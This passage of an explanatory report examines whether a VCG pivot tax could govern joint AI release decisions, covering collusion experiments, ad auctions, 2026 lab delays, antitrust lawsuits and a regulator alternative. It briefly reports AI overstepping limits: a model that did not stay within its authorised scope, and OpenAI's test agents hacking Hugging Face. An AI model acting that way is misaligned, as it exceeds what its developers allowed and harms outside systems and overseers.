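Chat changed the results substantially. The groups accepted Alpha and Delta, the majority's best result, in 63% of the first three rounds and 92% of the last three. The share of majority members who reported −60 for Beta rose from 56% to 72% over the same period, and the share who reported +60 for Delta rose from 53% to 86%.

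According to the chat logs, some people did not understand how to collude until others explained it. In three of the eight majority subgroups, members mentioned that the plan was unfair to the minority, but the subgroups quickly dropped the subject. Fewer people paid taxes in the groups with chat than in those without it, because successful colluders do not pay the tax.

Gantner and colleagues accept that allowing people to talk only with their own side may have encouraged rivalry between the two sides. They did not test what happens when all five members can talk together. Francesco Feri joined the three authors for the later journal article, which added a model in which people make errors and have beliefs about how closely the errors of others on their side match. They found that this model helps to explain the results.

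This experiment may underestimate how easily two labs could collude without talking. Collusion in the experiment required three people to act together, while in the running example it requires only B and C. Gantner and colleagues cite a survey of experimental markets, which found that firms that could not communicate rarely managed to collude but had some success when there were only two.

Keeping reports sealed may make manipulation less likely. The same paper describes a 2009 experiment by Kube and Puppe on the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their place in each voter's ranking. Voters seldom manipulated the result even when they knew the other voter's preferences. They manipulated it much more often when they also knew how the other voter had voted.

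### From students to companies

Subjects in these experiments had little money at stake. Healy's typically earned 40 to 50 cents per decision, and Gantner and colleagues paid theirs 5 cents per point. A lab with billions of dollars at stake would hire advisers to study the rule and would be unlikely to pay 20 for something worth 10, so the one-in-ten figure from the first experiment is probably a poor guide to how often a lab would misunderstand the tax.

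Better advice would not necessarily make reports truthful. Healy's subjects could calculate the effect of a report before submitting it, and still lied roughly half the time because many lies did not lower their payoffs. An adviser who knew that a false report would not lower a lab's payoff could also recommend one that raised a competitor's tax. Homma's subjects changed partners every round and did not compete in a market, so they had less reason to raise each other's taxes than a lab would.

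Advisers would also make collusion easier. In the Innsbruck experiment, some people failed to collude because they did not see how, and they learned from their partners once they could talk. Companies with good advisers would understand the strategy from the start. The low rate of collusion without chat is therefore weak evidence that competing labs would rarely collude, and the high rate with chat deserves more weight.

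On the other hand, a company may find it harder to report its value accurately. The experimenters told each person exactly what a project was worth to them, but a company has to forecast how a release would affect its business, and its executives may disagree. An honest company could therefore submit a badly wrong report. In the running example, an error of more than 8 billion by A alone could reverse the decision.

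The subjects also could not opt out of the tax once the experiment had begun, and none of them risked bankruptcy. Gantner and colleagues gave each minority member 15 euros at the start to cover likely losses. In Homma's experiment, the person who valued the project at 9 lost money whenever it went ahead under the tax but had to keep playing, whereas a lab in that position would try to leave the agreement.

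## Use in practice and the obstacles facing AI developers

Companies have used VCG payments mainly to sell online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction fills its advertising slots, and each winner pays for the clicks it takes away from the other advertisers.

### Selling advertising slots

Suppose a page has two advertising slots. An advertisement gets 100 clicks in the first slot and 60 in the second, and three advertisers value a click at $3, $2 and $1. If they all bid honestly, the $3 advertiser gets the first slot and the $2 advertiser gets the second. Without the $3 advertiser, the other two would each move up and get clicks worth $200 + $60 = $260 instead of $120, so the $3 advertiser pays the difference, $140. The $2 advertiser pays $60 because it keeps the $1 advertiser from getting 60 clicks in the second slot.

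Google's search auction used a simpler rule, the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Under this rule, the $3 advertiser would pay $2 a click and gain $100. If it bid $1.50 instead, it would get the second slot at $1 a click and gain $120, so it would do better by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Under VCG, it gains $160 by bidding honestly and only $120 by dropping to the second slot.

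Hal Varian and Christopher Harris of Google described the company's experience in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014). Google considered switching its search auction to VCG in 2002 but decided against it because its engineers were busy with the existing auction, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids. In one example, the same honest bids bring in $260 under the simpler rule and $200 under VCG. Google later used VCG for advertisements it places on other companies' web pages, and Facebook also built its advertising auction on VCG.

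### Why other organisers avoid VCG

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), by Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom, examines why VCG is rarely used. In one example, two radio licences are for sale. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others would each pay $2 billion for one licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing, because removing either of them would not raise the total value the other bidders could get.

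Collusion makes this worse. If a licence were worth only $0.5 billion to each of the two smaller bidders, the bidder who wants both should win. But if the two smaller bidders each bid $2 billion, they get the licences free. Labs B and C defeat the pivot tax the same way when they both report −40.

Low payments can also embarrass a government. New Zealand sold broadcasting licences by second-price auction in 1990, and the economist John McMillan reported that one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6.

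Two further objections, from Michael Rothkopf's *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007), apply directly to AI labs. First, companies dislike revealing what something is worth to them, because suppliers, customers and rivals can use the information. In the running example, A would learn from its $22 billion bill how much B and C together expected to lose. Second, the organiser can cheat. If the official secretly changed B's report from −12 to −19, A would pay $29 billion and could not detect the change, because the reports are sealed.

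No government is known to have made a public decision with a pivot tax. In the nearest case, a small trial that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1983, student fraternities used the tax for some of their own decisions. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives ranked spending bills by quadratic voting, a related method. They voted with tokens that had no other use instead of money, and each extra vote for the same bill took more tokens than the last.

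### An advertising auction compared with a release

| | Advertising auction | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Continuous | At most a few times a year |
| Typical stake | Cents or dollars | Billions of dollars |
| Evidence afterwards | Clicks and purchases | Slow and incomplete after a release, none after a hold |
| Who collects the money | The company selling the slots | Nobody at present |
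| Result of staying out | No advertisement | The lab can release its model alone |

An advertising company can test a new payment rule on a small share of its traffic and drop it if it fails. Advertisers can experiment too, since a bad bid costs little and they soon see the result. Labs would have to get their reports right with almost no practice, and one mistake could cost a lab more than an advertiser spends in a lifetime.

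The seller of an advertising slot also has a reason to run the auction, because it owns the slot and keeps the revenue. For a release decision, somebody would have to create a body to collect the pivot taxes, give it authority over the labs and stop it from profiting by inflating the taxes.

### Release decisions in late 2026

In late 2026, each lab still decided for itself whether to release a model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI's competitors neither voted on the decision nor compensated OpenAI for it.

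Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Several executives have called for more coordination. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), summarises the plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others.

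Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the first essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant or would follow through.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei writes that it calls for steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

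Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

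Altman and Brockman also describe the problem a joint procedure would address. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what they call "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

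These steps would give the labs common standards or outside scrutiny, but none gives one lab a binding vote on another's model. They also cover more than the choice between release and hold. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A tax on release would not have prevented that. The labs could apply the mechanism before training begins, but they would then have to estimate the value of a model whose abilities nobody yet knows.

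The delays of 2026 show that the simple model also needs to specify how long a hold lasts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Even so, Lab A might gain $30 billion from releasing a model now instead of never, but much less from releasing it now instead of six weeks later. The official would therefore have to fix the length of the hold before asking for reports.

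### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Even informal support for coordination has led to a lawsuit against AI developers. On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that the four competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

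The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown reduced the value of their AI subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or minutes. They treat Amodei's first essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google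 DeepMind for several weeks.

The endorsements alone seem weak evidence of an agreement to restrict output, since an executive can praise an essay without promising to do anything. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, because it describes competitors working together. But that work could have been sharing safety findings, which carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

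SpaceXAI responded by asking to be separated from the case and to have the claims against it moved to arbitration. The plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse, according to Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026). A ruling on that dispute would decide where the claims are heard, but not whether the companies agreed to anything. The central question was still undecided on 19 November, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

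The labs also face the opposite legal pressure, to hold models back. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property.

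### Sharing findings or agreeing on timing

US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a formal pause risks per se condemnation because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

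A safety argument might not save the pause even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient if the danger were an AI catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation.

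The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A lab that pauses by its own choice makes no agreement. Separate contracts between each lab and a common auditor, which runs tests and orders pauses, are easier to defend than a direct pact between labs. But the auditor would still restrict one lab's output because another lab failed a test. Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists. A private pivot tax would have the same problem, since it needs binding rules, reports from every lab and an enforceable bill.

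Sharing safety findings carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on when to release a model. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that this could be a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Labs warned that a model can break into a certain kind of server still decide for themselves what to do, while an agreement on when to release the model removes that independence and can directly reduce what customers can buy.

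US officials have shown little enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward suggested that existing law could accommodate safety coordination and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Former officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also rejected the need for an exemption, and Kanter argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

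These comments are reassuring about shared research, but much less so about a joint hold. The law firm Vinson & Elkins likewise considers joint safety tests lawful, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation. The Justice Department could issue new guidance or review a specific plan in advance. Either step would show how the department intended to enforce the law, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue.

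An American exemption would also leave foreign law in place. Article 101 of the EU treaty expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that bring improvements and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the labs would have to show that their scheme met the conditions.

### Payments that depend on a release

No reported court decision deals with a pivot tax between competitors, but US courts have judged other payments for staying out of a market. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that taught bar exam courses had divided the country between them. One left Georgia and received $100 from the other for each student enrolled there, plus a share of revenue. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

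The Court was more cautious in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), where a drug company had paid potential competitors to delay cheaper versions of its product. It held that courts should judge such payments under the rule of reason when they settle a patent dispute. AI labs deciding on a release would have no patent dispute to settle, so *Palmer* may be the closer comparison.

In the voluntary deal from the earlier section on money, B and C pay A to hold its model. This would probably be the riskiest version of the mechanism under antitrust law, because two companies would be directly paying a competitor to keep a product off the market, even though the deal leaves all three labs better off than a release would.

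The ordinary pivot tax avoids payments between rivals because the money goes to an outside collector. But B and C would still determine how much A had to pay to compete with them. If customers would leave B and C for A's better model, A would be paying the 22 billion tax for winning those customers.

This conflicts with the purpose of competition law. In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), several bowling centres sought damages because a takeover had kept struggling competitors in business. The Supreme Court denied them damages for profits lost to continued competition. B's lost business would be a similar harm, and customers who preferred A's model would benefit.

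The official could try to exclude such losses and count only other harms, such as the cost of defending against attacks that the model makes easier. In the running example, if 9 of B's 12 billion and 8 of C's 10 billion came from lost customers, B and C would report −3 billion and −2 billion, and A's tax would fall to 5 billion. But B and C would have a reason to report lost business as security costs, and the official would need a way to tell the difference.

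A tax imposed by statute would differ legally from a private agreement. Felstead argues that if Congress required labs to stop at specified thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. The same argument could apply to a compulsory pivot tax, but Congress would have to be willing to charge companies for competing.

### Published proposals for AI governance

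Researchers have begun to apply mechanism design to AI governance, but no published proposal appears to use a pivot tax for a joint release decision. A June 2026 proposal for a "Pigouvian matchmaker" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing activities according to the harm they cause others. The pivot tax rests on a similar principle, but a Pigouvian tax need not depend on whether someone changes a group's decision.

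*Resourced Authority* (August 2026) proposes a market and excludes catastrophic harm from it. The exclusion is sensible because a lab may be unable to pay after a catastrophe, as the earlier example of a shared risk showed. But the proposal therefore does not price the danger that most justifies a joint release decision.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more direct scheme for joint pauses. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which then pause similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. Developers don't have to report a release value. Because a failed test at one lab is enough to stop all of them, the scheme protects against the unilateralist's curse, but a false alarm at one lab can also stop the others. A lab that expects to lose money from a pause would have a reason to hide a failed test.

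### What a working pivot tax would need

A law or an enforceable contract would have to bind every lab that could release a comparable model. A voluntary accord would not be enough, because A does better by releasing alone and could leave when the tax came due.

Weak enforcement would cause a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models but does not let it block their deployment. The framework also lets a developer release its model after a deadline, even if the centre has not finished evaluating it. A pivot tax would need a rule barring release until the official had finished checking the reports.

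A body outside the group, such as a national treasury, would have to collect the pivot taxes. The official who handles the reports should not keep the revenue, and an auditor would have to confirm the totals without revealing each lab's figures to its competitors. The auditor's income could also raise doubts about its independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, objects that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a public body paid the auditor from a levy on all the labs, the auditor would depend less on one client.

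Checking the labs' stakes would be harder. To guard against collusion and cross-ownership, the official would need access to ownership records, contracts and internal forecasts. Share prices might offer some outside evidence for listed companies, but many things affect them at once. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, but this does not prove that the delay was profitable. The shares had fallen the week before, and Reuters had reported that day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement on encryption. OpenAI had no public share price, and Google's reflects many businesses besides AI.

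The scheme would also need legal cover for the joint decision as well as the exchange of information. A waiver for safety conversations, which Amodei requested in September, might let the labs discuss the design, but it would not necessarily authorise them to hold back one another's products or charge for their release. Congress could authorise this, but the officials' objections to a much smaller exemption suggest such a law would face strong opposition.

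### A regulator that can block a release

Amodei's preferred solution relies less on agreement between the labs. Under the principles in his second essay, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block training or deployment if safety had not kept pace with capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026, had already proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments.

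A regulator with the power to approve or block a release also needs a law to bind the labs, but it does not need to know what a release is worth to each of them. B and C would gain nothing by exaggerating their commercial losses, and nobody would have to pay to keep an unsafe model off the market. The regulator could consider harm to the public directly, whereas the pivot tax needs a separate body to estimate that harm and turn it into a hurdle. A body that could set a reliable hurdle would already have much of the information needed to decide on a release itself.

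Even with a hurdle for public harm, the pivot tax allows a dangerous model to be released if the release is worth enough to A. A regulator applying a fixed safety standard would ignore A's gain, so it could block a release whose benefits exceeded its harms, but A could not get a dangerous model approved by offering more money.

A regulator would help with the unilateralist's curse too. Suppose a regulator checked each model and passed unsafe ones 10% of the time, independently of the labs' mistakes. In the earlier example of five labs, the chance of at least one unsafe release would fall from 41% to about 5%. The improvement would be smaller if the regulator relied on the labs' own tests, because it would then tend to make the same mistakes as the labs.

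Private evidence would remain a problem. A could hide a bad result from the regulator, and B could exaggerate the danger of A's model without paying for it. Embedded evaluators would make both easier to detect, but only if they could see the relevant tests and report freely. The regulator would also need enough staff to keep up with new models, and protection from companies that wanted to write rules smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

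Congress had not created such a regulator by the end of November. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely. If Congress created the regulator, it could still add a pivot tax for models that passed the safety tests. But the labs would then be arguing mainly over customers that B and C expected to lose to a better product, and competition law gives B and C no right to keep those customers.
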